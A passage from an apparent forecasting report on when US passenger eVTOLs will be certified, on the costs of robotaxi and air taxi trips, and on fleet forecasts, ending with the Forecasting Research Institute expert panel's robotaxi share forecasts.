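Joby plans to finish its own flight tests of the TIA aircraft in the first half of 2027, while FAA pilots train on it. The FAA pilots would then start the tests that count toward certification. Until it has a type certificate, Joby can carry paying passengers only under a federal pilot program. Its policy chief says that such flights "will be tied to substantial TIA flight testing". If Joby keeps to this schedule, its first paid US flights are unlikely to come before the second half of 2027. It hopes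 to add the aircraft to Blade, its New York helicopter service, that year.

Archer announced its plans on 9 November. It aims to make the piloted transition by the end of 2026. It must then log 50 hours of flight tests and share the data with the FAA before it can ask for a vertical-flight version of its demonstration permit, known as a market survey certificate. Its chief executive, Adam Goldstein, intends to be the first passenger, in 2027.

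Market survey flights cannot earn revenue, according to AAM Nation's *2025 a big year for AAM electric air taxi testing* (2026). The two companies' 2027 targets therefore differ, although the press reported them together. Joby aims to carry paying customers, while Archer plans to carry people for free on market survey flights. Archer also wants to carry passengers under the federal pilot program, but in May it had expected to begin US commercial operations under that program in 2026.

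### The US pilot program

President Trump created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP) by executive order in June 2025. It pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators, which can fly real missions before the FAA certifies their aircraft. The FAA will use the results to write rules. In March 2026 the government chose eight projects, which now span 28 states.

The first missions, in July, used runway airplanes rather than eVTOLs. Two of Beta's CX300s relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Blacksburg, Virginia, to Baltimore. Other operators later used the CX300 for hospital and disaster-response flights in Texas and North Carolina and for test deliveries of radioactive medicines in Utah, according to AIN. Joby sent a self-flying Cessna, a conventional airplane with a safety pilot aboard, across the country and back. The helicopter operator Bristow flew a vertical-takeoff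 aircraft in Louisiana, but it was Elroy Air's Chaparral, an uncrewed hybrid-electric cargo aircraft.

Joby also demonstrated its air taxi in Texas and Florida. None of these were paid passenger flights. The FAA has clarified that aircraft in the program can be used commercially, but a maker must be well into certification testing before it can sell seats. Unlike a demonstration, for which the company can pick the day and the weather, a paid service has to run to a timetable and keep passengers safe when something breaks.

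The flights are useful for testing charging, airport procedures and coordination with air traffic controllers. But they are weak evidence about when eVTOLs will carry passengers, because most of the reported missions used aircraft that take off from runways.

### China, Europe and the Gulf

China's aviation regulator gave EHang's EH216-S a type certificate in October 2023, several years before any US maker is likely to get one. The EH216-S is simpler than its US rivals because it has no wing, so it never has to switch from vertical to wing-borne flight.

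EHang's permissions are narrow. AAM International's *What is the Future of Advanced Air Mobility in 2026?* (2026) calls the EH216-S's passenger certification "limited". The 2025 operators' certificates cover sightseeing from designated sites, not trips across a city. The delay at Hefei came nearly three years after the type certificate, so forecasters should not assume that US service will follow quickly once the FAA certifies an aircraft.

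Europe has strict rules for air taxis and has not certified one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published special requirements for these aircraft in 2019. To carry paying passengers or fly over cities, an aircraft must be able to keep flying and land safely after a failure such as the loss of a motor. The chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, the same standard as for airliners. AAM Nation (2026) notes that Vertical Aerospace is seeking approval from EASA and the British regulator together. The aviation news site AVI-GO reports that the company's test campaign runs through 2028.

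The United Arab Emirates is trying to start service before the FAA finishes its certification work. Morgan Lewis' *Taking to the Skies* (2026) reports that the country issued rules in July 2025 on who may operate air taxis and how to certify them, and that the rules let air taxis share landing sites with helicopters. According to AVI-GO, the regulator has put Archer's Midnight on a path to a restricted type certificate, which would allow limited commercial flights. If Archer starts selling tickets in Abu Dhabi under that certificate, people will reasonably disagree about whether it counts as certified passenger service.

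Dubai is the closest to a launch. Joby has exclusive rights to run air taxis there for six years, and in November 2026 the regulator certified the second of the two landing sites for the first route. But service cannot begin until the aircraft and the operation are approved, according to Browning's *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service* (2026). The regulator had earlier expected to complete certification in the third quarter of 2026. *UAE flying taxis* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in mid-October the regulator's staff were still in California going through the requirements with Joby and Archer, and that Joby's local company needed an operator's certificate.

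The launch is planned for the second quarter of 2027, though a Dubai official told The National only that this was the most probable date. It is possible because the local regulator can approve a small operation without waiting for the FAA. But under Joby's plan, FAA pilots would make their test flights no earlier than about the same time, so Dubai would have to either delay the launch or accept the aircraft on less evidence than the FAA requires.

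### Lilium and Volocopter

A maker has almost nothing to sell until a regulator approves its aircraft, so it depends on investors to pay its engineers. Each year of delay adds a year of salaries, and investors become less willing to pay with each missed deadline. Two German companies went bankrupt this way.

Lilium was developing a jet with rows of small electric fans in its wings. It had agreed a certification basis with both EASA and the FAA, but the jet had never flown with a person aboard. In October 2024, when Lilium needed money to continue, a committee of the German parliament declined to support a €50 million loan guarantee. Lilium filed for insolvency soon afterwards. A group of investors agreed to rescue the company, but their money did not arrive in time, and Lilium filed again in February 2025. In November 2025, Archer announced that it had completed its purchase of Lilium's patents.

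Volocopter got closer. Its two-seat VoloCity had flown with pilots for years, and the company planned to carry passengers during the 2024 Paris Olympics. It did not get its European certificate in time and filed for insolvency that December, while still expecting certification in 2025. Diamond Aircraft, a Chinese-owned Austrian manufacturer, bought the business. AVI-GO gives 2027 as the new target for the VoloCity, with a simpler aircraft, the VoloXPro, due for approval in a light sport category by the end of 2026.

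Both failures show that a company may not survive to finish its remaining tests. A forecast for one company should therefore be later, or less confident, than a calculation based only on how long those tests will take.

Joby and Archer have far more money. Joby had $2.2 billion at the end of September 2026 and expects to use about $400 million in the second half of the year. At that rate its cash would last until about the middle of 2029, although it has agreed to buy a defence company for $500 million. Archer's cash fell from about $1.8 billion at the end of March to $1.4 billion at the end of September. At that rate, about $200 million a quarter, it would run out around the middle of 2028. The industry report that Hilotin cites puts Archer's certificate in 2028 at the earliest, so Archer will probably have to raise more money before it can sell a certified aircraft.

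### From percentages to a date

The FAA's progress on Joby's certification has been uneven, which makes it hard to extrapolate. In November 2025, Joby had completed about 70% of its part of stage four and the FAA just over 50% of its own, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Live* (2025). In February, Joby (2026) reported a record rise of 18 points on the FAA's side. That would have taken the FAA to at least 68%, so it gained at most 10 points over the next eight months to reach 78% in October.

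At that winter's pace, the FAA would finish its remaining 22 percentage points in about four months, by early 2027. At the pace since then, it would take about a year and a half, until the spring of 2028. The slower estimate is probably better, because companies tend to complete the easy items first. But the percentage doesn't measure how hard the remaining items are, and nobody outside Joby and the FAA can see which ones are still open.

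Archer's record shows that a company's descriptions of its progress can mislead, as its numbers can. In November 2024 Archer was "nearing completion" of phase three, according to Automotive World's *Archer announces third quarter 2024 results* (2024), but it took another 18 months to finish.

Counts of test flights are no better. Joby made more than 600 flights in 2025, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and they are good evidence that the aircraft works. But FAA pilots had not made any TIA flights by November 2026. A year earlier, Joby expected those flights to start within a few months, in early 2026. It now expects them to start around mid-2027, which is a longer wait than it expected a year ago.

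The amount of flying the FAA still requires is a better guide to certification timing than manufacturers' target dates. AIN's *Advanced Air Mobility Edges Towards Commercial Launch* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Sergio Cecutta of SMG Consulting ruled out any type certificate for a passenger eVTOL that year. Manufacturers were still talking about 2026, but Cecutta reasoned from the number of hours that aircraft would have to fly under Type Inspection Authorization (TIA), and he was right.

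Joby's policy chief says TIA flight testing typically takes six to 18 months, so a July 2027 start would put the end roughly between January 2028 and January 2029. Joby intends to fly several aircraft at once to shorten the testing, but the start could also slip again. Hilotin quotes an early 2026 estimate that gave a 20–30% chance of one US certificate in 2027. That now looks too high, because Joby would have to start on time and then finish faster than is typical. The first US type certificate for a passenger eVTOL will most likely come in 2028, and 2029 is more likely than 2027.

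## Cost and engineering calculations for robotaxis and air taxis

California's permits let Waymo sell rides, and a type certificate would let an air taxi company do the same. But unless enough people will pay what a trip costs, a company can expand only as long as investors cover its losses. Analysts therefore estimate the cost of a trip, compare it with existing taxi fares, and calculate how many vehicles the market could support.

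### What a robotaxi ride costs

The basic sum is

cost per passenger mile = (V + S + O) / M

where V is the loss in the cars' value (depreciation), S is the pay of remote staff, O is the cost of charging, cleaning, repair and insurance, and M is the number of miles driven with a rider aboard. All four cover the same period. An empty car adds to the costs but not to M, so the result is also the cost per mile driven divided by the share of miles with a rider.

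In Waymo's California filings, the share of miles driven with passengers fell from 58.9% in the second quarter of 2026 to 52.1% in the third. If the cost per mile driven stayed the same, the cost per passenger mile rose by 13%, since 0.589/0.521 is 1.13. At $1 per mile driven, it would have risen from $1.70 to $1.92. The true rise was probably smaller, because parking and some depreciation cost the same however far a car drives. Hubbard found that remote help, however, does rise with mileage.

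Waymo is replacing its Jaguars with the Ojai, an electric van that Zeekr builds in China. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) estimates that the van costs about $38,000, that a 102.5% tariff raises this to about $78,000, and that Waymo's sensors and computers add roughly $25,000. MGR Online includes a further 25% charge on imported vehicles, which puts the tariff as high as 127.5% and would bring the total to about $111,000.

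Morgan Stanley's estimate is higher, at $125,000. Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla* reports that this includes about $85,000 for the driverless equipment. More recent reports give much lower figures for the equipment, and The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* gives an expected cost of less than $20,000. The Next Web also reports that the tariff applies to a reduced value because Waymo imports stripped-down bodies. A total of about $100,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate, half of Morgan Stanley's $200,000 figure for a Jaguar.

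The tariff matters less per mile than per car. *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools* (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the investment bank Goldman Sachs, uses a working life of about 400,000 miles for a shared driverless car. Over that distance, the van costs 25 to 28 cents a mile, including 10 to 12 cents for the tariff. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts that depreciation will fall from about 35 cents a mile in 2025 to 14 cents in 2035. Without the tariff, the Ojai would already be close to the 2035 figure, at 16 cents a mile.

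### Staff, insurance and fares

Remote staff cost less per mile the more cars each worker can look after. Goldman Sachs assumes that one worker handled six cars in 2025 and will handle 26 in 2035. Waymo already seems to exceed 26. It told the US Senate that about 70 remote assistants are typically on shift, and it had more than 3,000 cars at the time, or over 40 per assistant. But not all of those cars were on the road at once, and Goldman may be counting other jobs as well. Pony.ai reports about 30 cars per worker in some places.

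If a remote worker costs $30 an hour and each car covers ten miles in an hour, remote assistance costs 50 cents a mile with six cars per worker, about 12 cents with 26, and about 8 cents with 40. Most of the saving comes from the increase from six cars to 26, so remote assistance probably no longer determines whether Waymo makes money. These figures exclude the cost of the people who clean the cars and collect stranded ones.

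Insurance costs may have further to fall. In 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that insurance cost 50 cents a mile, more than depreciation, and forecast that it would fall to 23 cents by 2040. If insurance claims for Waymo's cars stay around 90% below those for human drivers, 50 cents is hard to justify for long. Halving it would save 25 cents a mile, twice as much as removing the tariff on the van.

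Ordinary ride-hailing in the United States costs passengers a little over $2 a mile. A robotaxi that charged $2 and carried a rider for 52.1% of its miles would take in $1.04 per mile driven. Depreciation and insurance alone came to 85 cents a mile in Goldman's 2025 figures, which leaves 19 cents for staff, electricity, cleaning and repairs. On those numbers, a robotaxi charging ordinary fares would at best roughly break even. Waymo can probably charge more than $2 a mile, because its California rides average only 4.25 miles and short rides usually cost more per mile. At $3, it would take in $1.56 per mile driven and have a reasonable margin before research and head office costs.

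Research and corporate overheads add a lot to the cost per mile while the fleet is small. An earlier Goldman Sachs forecast put the cost of running a robotaxi at $3.13 a mile, but at $184 a mile in 2024 with those overheads included. It expected the running cost to fall below $1 a mile by 2030. Goldman's 2026 forecast moved that date to 2035, partly because its analysts changed their model to account better for empty miles. Over the same period, Goldman raised its forecast for the US fleet.

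### The power needed to hover

The cost of an air taxi flight depends first on physics. To hover, an aircraft must push air down hard enough to hold up its own weight. The power this takes is

P = T^1.5 / (FM × sqrt(2ρA))

where P is power in watts, T is thrust in newtons (equal to the aircraft's weight in a hover), ρ is the density of the air, and A is the total area that the rotors sweep. FM, the figure of merit, is the efficiency of the rotors compared with ideal ones.

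The formula follows from Newton's laws. Air passes through the rotors at speed v and reaches a final speed w below them. Each second a mass of air ρAv gains speed w, so T = ρAvw. The rotors deliver power Tv, which equals the kinetic energy the air gains each second, ½ρAvw². Combining the two equations gives w = 2v, so T = 2ρAv² and v = sqrt(T/(2ρA)). Multiplying v by T gives the power of an ideal rotor, and dividing by FM accounts for the losses in real blades.

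*eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes an aircraft like Joby's S4, with a maximum mass of 2,177 kg and six rotors, each 2.9 metres across.

- The thrust is 2,177 × 9.81, or about 21,360 newtons.
- The rotor area is 6 × π × 1.45², or about 39.6 square metres.
- At sea level, where ρ is 1.225 kg per cubic metre, v is about 14.8 metres per second.
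- An ideal rotor would need about 317 kilowatts (kW).
- With a figure of merit of 0.75, a typical value for a good rotor, the aircraft needs about 420 kW.

This is about 60% of the 690 kW that the motors can deliver in Zongo and Wei's model, which leaves power for climbing and for compensating if a motor fails. The result is in line with other studies. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024) calculates 362 kW for its aircraft, and Uber's original specification for an air taxi allowed 500 kW.

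Because thrust has an exponent of 1.5 in the formula for hover power, an aircraft that is 10% heavier needs 15% more power to hover. Doubling the rotor area cuts the power by 29%. A design with small fans, like Lilium's, therefore needs a lot of power to hover, while large rotors take up more room on a landing pad.

An air taxi can hover briefly without using much of its battery. Motors and electronics waste some energy, so at the 85% efficiency that Zongo and Wei assume, the battery must supply about 500 kW during hover. One minute of hovering takes 8 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 6% of a 136 kWh battery. Hovering for five minutes while waiting for a landing pad would use about 30%.

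### What is left of the battery

An air taxi needs much less power to cruise, when its wing provides the lift, than to hover. In *Future Pathways for eVTOLs*, Janning, Armanini and Fasel (2024) used a computer model at Imperial College London to design four air taxis. Each had to carry a pilot and four passengers on a 70 km trip that NASA devised as a standard test of such designs. The four designs need 235–297 kW to hover and 89–157 kW to cruise.

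One of the four balances cost, speed and emissions. It carries a 122.5 kWh battery, and the trip itself uses little more than a third of that capacity.

| What the capacity is for | kWh | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowance for ageing, until replacement | 24.5 | 20% |
| Unused charge at the top and bottom, to protect the battery | 19.6 | 16% |
| Reserve for 20 more minutes of cruising | 33.0 | 27% |
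| The 70 km trip, including take-off and landing | 45.4 | 37% |

The safety reserve cannot shrink for short trips, so range is very sensitive to the battery's energy density. Janning and colleagues assume 400 watt-hours per kilogram for the whole battery pack, which they call a mid-term industry target. *The Feasibility of Electric Air Taxis* (2023) gives 150 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram for lithium-ion batteries.

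At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, a pack of the same weight would hold 76.5 kWh, 37% less. After the same deductions, about 16 kWh would be left for the trip, and the range would fall by about two thirds, from 70 km to less than 25 km. The designers could keep the full 122.5 kWh, but the pack would weigh 184 kg more, nearly as much as two passengers with their luggage, and the heavier aircraft would need more power.

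Emergencies can require an even larger battery. The German design in *Battery-Electric Powertrain System Design for the HorizonUAM Multirotor Air Taxi Concept* (2023) has four packs for its main rotors. The packs are sized for an emergency in which two of the four must deliver 1.5 times their normal power, rather than for ordinary flight.

Traffic is a smaller problem. Zongo and Wei simulated about 72,000 flight sections in which aircraft had to steer around one another. The detours usually added less than 1.5% to energy use in cruise, and an extra reserve of 4–5% covered the great majority of cases. The worst case, in the most crowded airspace, added 44%.

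### Charging and trips per day

An air taxi earns nothing on the ground, so its owner wants to charge it quickly, but fast charging wears out the battery sooner. Engineers give the charging rate as a multiple of battery capacity per hour: at 1C an empty battery takes an hour to fill, and at 4C it takes 15 minutes. The four Imperial designs illustrate this trade-off.

| Aim of the design | Charging rate | Minutes on the ground | Flights a day | Battery life (charges) | Cost per flight |
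| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most profit | 4C | 5 | 21 | 845 | €108 |
| Lowest cost per flight | 1.9C | 10 | 17 | 2,015 | €95 |
| Balance of cost, time and emissions | 1.15C | 19 | 11 | 4,165 | €108 |
| Lowest emissions | 1C | 24 | 9 | 5,723 | €130 |

Frequent flights make one design the most profitable, even though it wears out 6.5 batteries a year, which account for a fifth of its costs. The times on the ground exclude boarding, so the higher flight counts are optimistic.

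The charging rate may be optimistic too. The Lucid Air, a luxury electric car, charges from 10% to 80% in 33 minutes on a powerful charger, an average of about 1.3C, which is close to the slower designs in the table. Charging also slows as a battery fills, so an operator saves time by keeping the aircraft only partly charged, but this leaves less energy to spare for a long flight.

### Cost per seat mile

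*Like Uber or Like Buses?* (Cao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the most detailed recent estimate of air taxi costs. It models a network linking Los Angeles International Airport with eight other landing sites, 8.5 to 29 miles away. In the model, thirty piloted aircraft with four passenger seats each compete with Uber for travellers, who weigh the fare against the time saved. The table gives the operating cost in cents per seat per mile flown, counting empty seats.

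| Cost | Every fare $3 a mile | Fares set by route and hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the landing sites | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Pilots | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Maintenance | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Replacement batteries | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| Administration | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Electricity | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Insurance | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Total | 150.3 | 127.9 |

Flexible fares lower costs because the operator shifts towards longer routes, where aircraft spend more of their time cruising. Electricity is one of the smallest costs, so cheaper power would hardly change the fare.

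Fares also have to cover the empty seats. With flexible fares, passengers fill 67% of the seats, counting flights that only reposition an aircraft, so the operating cost is about $1.91 per passenger mile. Buying the aircraft and building the landing sites costs $89 million, which adds about 25 cents per seat mile when spread over 15 years without interest.

The network still makes $123,000 a day before those capital costs. The average passenger pays about $74, similar to the most expensive Uber rides on the same routes, which average $45 to $78. At a flat $3 a mile, the average ticket is $36 and the daily profit falls to $52,000.

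These results depend on keeping the aircraft busy. Each makes more than 30 passenger flights a day, far more than the Imperial designs, though over shorter distances. Landing sites, insurance and capital cost the same no matter how little the aircraft fly, and together they come to about 67 cents per seat mile. If bad weather or slow charging halved the flying, the cost per seat mile would rise by at least 67 cents. The price of the aircraft matters less. The study uses Joby's own figure of $1.3 million per aircraft, and a price of $3 million would add about 21 cents per seat mile.

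Other studies give very different estimates. Janning and colleagues' costs work out at €0.55 to €0.75 per seat mile, at most half of Berkeley's. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) finds that even with every seat full, fares would have to be €4.10 to €8.50 per kilometre (roughly €7 to €14 a mile) to cover costs and a 10% profit. Trip length explains part of the difference, because a short flight spreads the cost of take-off, landing and time on the ground over fewer miles.

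Price assumptions explain much of the remaining difference between estimates. Janning and colleagues tested their model on a trip that an earlier study had costed at €288 and got €128, although their physical results for the aircraft were almost the same. They assumed a battery price of €115 per kWh instead of €340, pilots at about €40 an hour instead of €85, and lower overheads. They call their costs optimistic. The Berkeley figures are a better guide for the first services because they itemize landing-site costs and use a helicopter pilot's pay of $61 an hour. But they still assume that a new kind of aircraft will fly all day with few interruptions.

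Removing the pilot from an air taxi would save about a quarter of the operating cost and free a seat for a fifth passenger, so the cost per seat mile could fall by about 40%, excluding the cost of ground supervision. This is the commercial argument for pilotless designs such as Wisk's, though some passengers may refuse to board one.

### Forecasts of robotaxi fleets

Analysts forecast robotaxi revenue by multiplying the number of cars by the rides per car and the fare per ride. In 2025, Goldman Sachs predicted that the US would have 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with revenue of $7 billion and about 8% of the ride-hailing market. In April 2026, it raised its forecast to 62,750 cars and $19 billion, which increased the implied annual revenue per car from $200,000 to about $300,000.

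The revision could bring robotaxis close to deployment at scale, defined here as 20% of US ride-hailing trips. In Chang and colleagues' worst case for human drivers, robotaxis take 16% of US and Canadian bookings by 2030, and every robotaxi ride replaces a ride with a human driver. Their main forecast is that human drivers will lose only 5%, because passengers change their habits slowly and robotaxis take time to gain share in each city.

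This forecast depends most on how many rides each car can give. Chang and colleagues estimate that each Waymo gave 24 rides a day in 2025 and expect about 40 in 2030. If the average ride length and empty miles per ride stayed the same as today, a car giving 40 rides would drive about 330 miles a day, roughly twice what Waymo's California cars drive now. Waymo could get closer to 40 rides by cutting empty miles or running more cars at night, when few people want a ride. If cars still gave 24 rides a day in 2030, the 26,000 US cars that Goldman expects Waymo to have would provide 4.4 million rides a week instead of 7.1 million.

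Goldman expected Waymo to average 960,000 US rides a week over 2026, but the best estimate for September is about 600,000. Although the fleet was smaller than expected, most of the shortfall came from fewer rides per car. This is a poor start for a forecast that assumes rides per car will rise every year.

Goldman expects about 1 million robotaxis worldwide in 2030, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that 705,000 of them would be in China, up from 14,000 in 2026. Cars there are much cheaper, at under $40,000 including the driverless equipment. Goldman earlier forecast a few million robotaxis worldwide by 2030, so it has become less optimistic about the world as a whole, though more optimistic about the United States.

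Goldman predicts about 6 million robotaxis in 2035. Boston Consulting Group (2026) expects between 700,000 and 3 million, because it gives more weight to regulation and the difficulty of running a safe and profitable service. S&P Global Mobility forecast in 2023 that companies would buy fewer than 800,000 robotaxis and similar shared vehicles in 2035. The gap between S&P and Goldman is smaller than it looks, because S&P's figure covers one year's sales and Goldman's covers the whole fleet. But Goldman's fleet would still have to grow by an average of a million cars a year from 2030 to 2035, which is more than S&P expects companies to buy in 2035. S&P's forecast assumes that robotaxis will remain within small areas that their operators have tested thoroughly, an assumption that Waymo's expansion to 15 cities has made less convincing.

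All three of these forecasters have a business interest in predicting a large new market, though this does not make their numbers wrong. Goldman warns in its report that it does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest, and it names Alphabet, Tesla and Uber among the shares it expects to benefit. S&P Global Mobility sells forecasts to the car industry, and Boston Consulting Group advises companies on strategy.

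Goldman also expects driverless trucks to become cheaper per mile than trucks with drivers in 2028. It estimates that the cost per mile will fall from $8.56 in 2025 to $2.03 in 2035 for a driverless truck, and rise from $2.55 to $2.84 over the same period for a truck with a driver. The drop for driverless trucks depends on spreading the cost of equipment and remote staff over many more miles. Aurora had only ten driverless trucks at the end of 2025, while Goldman forecasts about 24,000 in the United States in 2030.

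### Supply of cars

Factory output is not currently limiting Waymo's growth. By mid-August 2026 Waymo had imported more than 2,600 Ojai vans that year, about 350 a month, which was almost three times the rate at which its fleet was growing. Some of the new vans replace Jaguars, and others were waiting in Arizona for their equipment. But the vans would have to arrive more than three times as fast for Waymo to meet its target for the end of 2027.

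US rules limit production more strictly for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's. A company can get an exemption for at most 2,500 of them a year for two years, according to Chang and colleagues. Unless regulators change that rule, one company could supply no more than 5,000 such vehicles, or 8% of the US robotaxi fleet that Goldman expects in 2030.

### How many air taxis a city could use

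In the Berkeley study, an air taxi operator in Los Angeles gets the highest return on investment with 50 aircraft. Beyond that, the operator has to buy more land for parking and cut fares to fill the extra seats. The threshold for deployment at scale is about a thousand aircraft worldwide, or 20 networks of that size. Few airports have as many passengers as Los Angeles or such bad traffic around them, so airport trips alone would probably not be enough to reach that threshold.

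Early forecasts of a mass market relied on much lower prices. Uber, which was then promoting its own air taxi division, set a target equivalent to €19 per person for a shared 70 km flight. Janning and colleagues estimate €35 to €49, even with their optimistic prices. Uber assumed that an aircraft cruises at 320 km/h and flies 2,080 hours a year, while the Imperial designs cruise at 154 to 259 km/h and fly 1,131 to 1,634 hours.

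Price also limits who will switch. Janning and colleagues cite research finding that travellers would pay about 72% more than the cost of driving to save a lot of time. Their balanced design saves enough time, but the trip costs €40, compared with €11 for driving alone in a petrol car. People who would otherwise take a taxi are much more likely to switch, which is why the Berkeley study compares air taxis with Uber.

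That comparison assumes Uber's fares stay the same, but Goldman thinks robotaxi fares could eventually fall to $1 a mile or less. At $1 a mile, a ride from the airport to Anaheim, the highest-earning route in the Berkeley model, would cost about $35 instead of $77. The flight would cost the operator about $55 per passenger, based on the network's average of $1.91 per passenger mile.

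## Surveys of experts and forecasters

A cost model can show whether a robotaxi ride would be profitable, but not whether a regulator will order the cars off the freeway or how soon people will trust them. Surveys collect numerical forecasts from many people who are asked to weigh all of these factors together. The most useful survey for AI and robotaxis is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. None of the 18 questions in its first three rounds was about air taxis.

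### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the US public.

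The institute drew up lists of about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 took part, so the panel could easily attract people with unusual views. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who joined. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, and an economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month may differ in such traits from one who declines.

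Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters earn $1,000. But superforecasters spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, twice as long as experts do.

### How the institute settles and scores questions

Each question has written rules for deciding the answer. The institute uses published data where it can. If no data have been published, it asks panelists on the closing date for their best estimate of the true value.

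Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, and the scoring rules reward honesty. For a yes-or-no question, a panelist who gives a probability r gets a score of (r − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better. Someone who really believes the probability is p expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest when r equals p, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

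When forecasting a quantity, panelists usually give its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The scoring penalizes an overestimate of the 25th percentile three times as much as an equally large underestimate, and the reverse holds for the 75th percentile. Panelists therefore do best by giving the values they believe.

None of this helps much with a forecast for 2050, because nobody can score it for decades. The institute hopes to find out who is accurate about the next few years and then look at what those people expect for later years.

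### How the groups differ

Experts generally expect faster change than the public. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts that bear clearly on the speed of AI progress. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%.

One of these questions closely matches the threshold for deployment at scale, a fifth of US work hours. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts typically gave a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less and a 25% chance that it would be more than 28%.

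The answers may also be slightly low because of a mistake in the background information. Panelists saw an estimate that AI was assisting 2% of work hours in late 2024, a figure later revised to about 4%. Anyone who multiplied up from 2% would have given a higher answer starting from 4%.

Superforecasters mostly agree with the experts. Where they differ, superforecasters usually expect less progress. But in spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or the public (2037).

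An expert's field makes little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in only 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The panel's economists are no more sceptical than its other experts, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI forecasts.

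### The robotaxi question

In the panel's first survey, respondents estimated what share of US ride-hailing trips Level 4 vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. For 2030, the median expert answered 20%, which is also the threshold for deployment at scale. The public's median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

Panelists started from an estimate of 0.27% for late 2024, which the institute calculated by dividing Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by a US total of about 13.6 million. But the 36,000 figure is from April 2025, when Waymo was giving 250,000 rides a week. In late October 2024 it was giving 150,000 a week, or about 0.16% of the US total.

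The superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also helped write the panel's first paper, explained his answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He thought robotaxis were at the start of the steep part of an adoption curve and assumed their share would double every year. Three doublings from 0.27% give 2.2% for 2027, and three more give 17.3% for 2030.

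The median expert gave 7.3% for 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure, but gave a figure only slightly higher than Mayland's for 2030. The expert medians imply that the share triples every year until 2027, then grows by 40% a year.

Experts with high forecasts argued that self-driving cars already work and that technologies tend to improve quickly once in everyday use. They also expected more driving to produce more data, which would make the cars safer and allow still more driving. Those with low forecasts cited years of broken promises. They thought Waymo had to adapt its system to each city, down to individual intersections, so success in Phoenix would not carry over to Boston.

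Mayland suspects that many experts saw how fast AI was improving and assumed that robotaxis would spread at a similar rate. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, since a company still has to expand city by city and satisfy each regulator.

He also considered that Tesla might turn many existing cars into robotaxis with a software update, which would make his forecast too low, or that an accident might lead regulators to hold the industry back. A single year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's answer.

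### The share in 2026

Waymo probably provided around 600,000 rides a week in September 2026, or 86,000 a day, which is 0.63% of the same 13.6 million. The plausible range of 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week gives a share of 0.58% to 0.74%. Including Zoox and Tesla would raise the share a little, but the market has probably grown since 2024, which would lower it. If the market grew by 10% a year, Waymo's share would be nearer 0.5%.

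The table shows the share each forecast implies for September 2026, assuming steady growth from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The superforecasters' figure for 2027 is also calculated by assuming steady growth.

| Forecast | September 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert | 1.8% | 7.3% | 20% |
| Mayland | 0.9% | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.7% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Estimate from Waymo's rides | 0.6% | – | – |

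The actual share is closest to the median superforecaster's forecast, and much closer to Mayland's path than to the experts'. Even Herger's estimate of about 920,000 rides a week, which is probably too high, would put the share just under 1%.

Full-year figures are lower still. Infobae reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, about 0.3% of the US total for the year. Doubling that share every year gives 1.2% for 2027 and 9.7% for 2030. The question was about trips "in the years 2027 and 2030", so the full-year count is arguably the right one, and by that count even Mayland's forecast looks high.

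The expert median for 2027 would require nearly 7 million rides a week, which is now almost impossible to reach. If Waymo met its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and each car gave 24 rides a day, it would provide about 3.4 million rides a week, or 3.5% of the market.

A 20% share in 2030 is still possible, but would take about 19 million rides a week even if the market did not grow. Waymo's rides, or those of all robotaxi companies together, would have to double every 10 months from September 2026 to the end of 2030. They took 11 months to double before March 2026 and have grown at about half that pace since. In California, September's rides were 50% higher than a year earlier. Hubbard considers this a fairer comparison than the whole quarter, because protests in Los Angeles had reduced ridership in the summer of 2025. For an 8% share, rides would have to double about every 14 months,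 which is closer to their recent growth.

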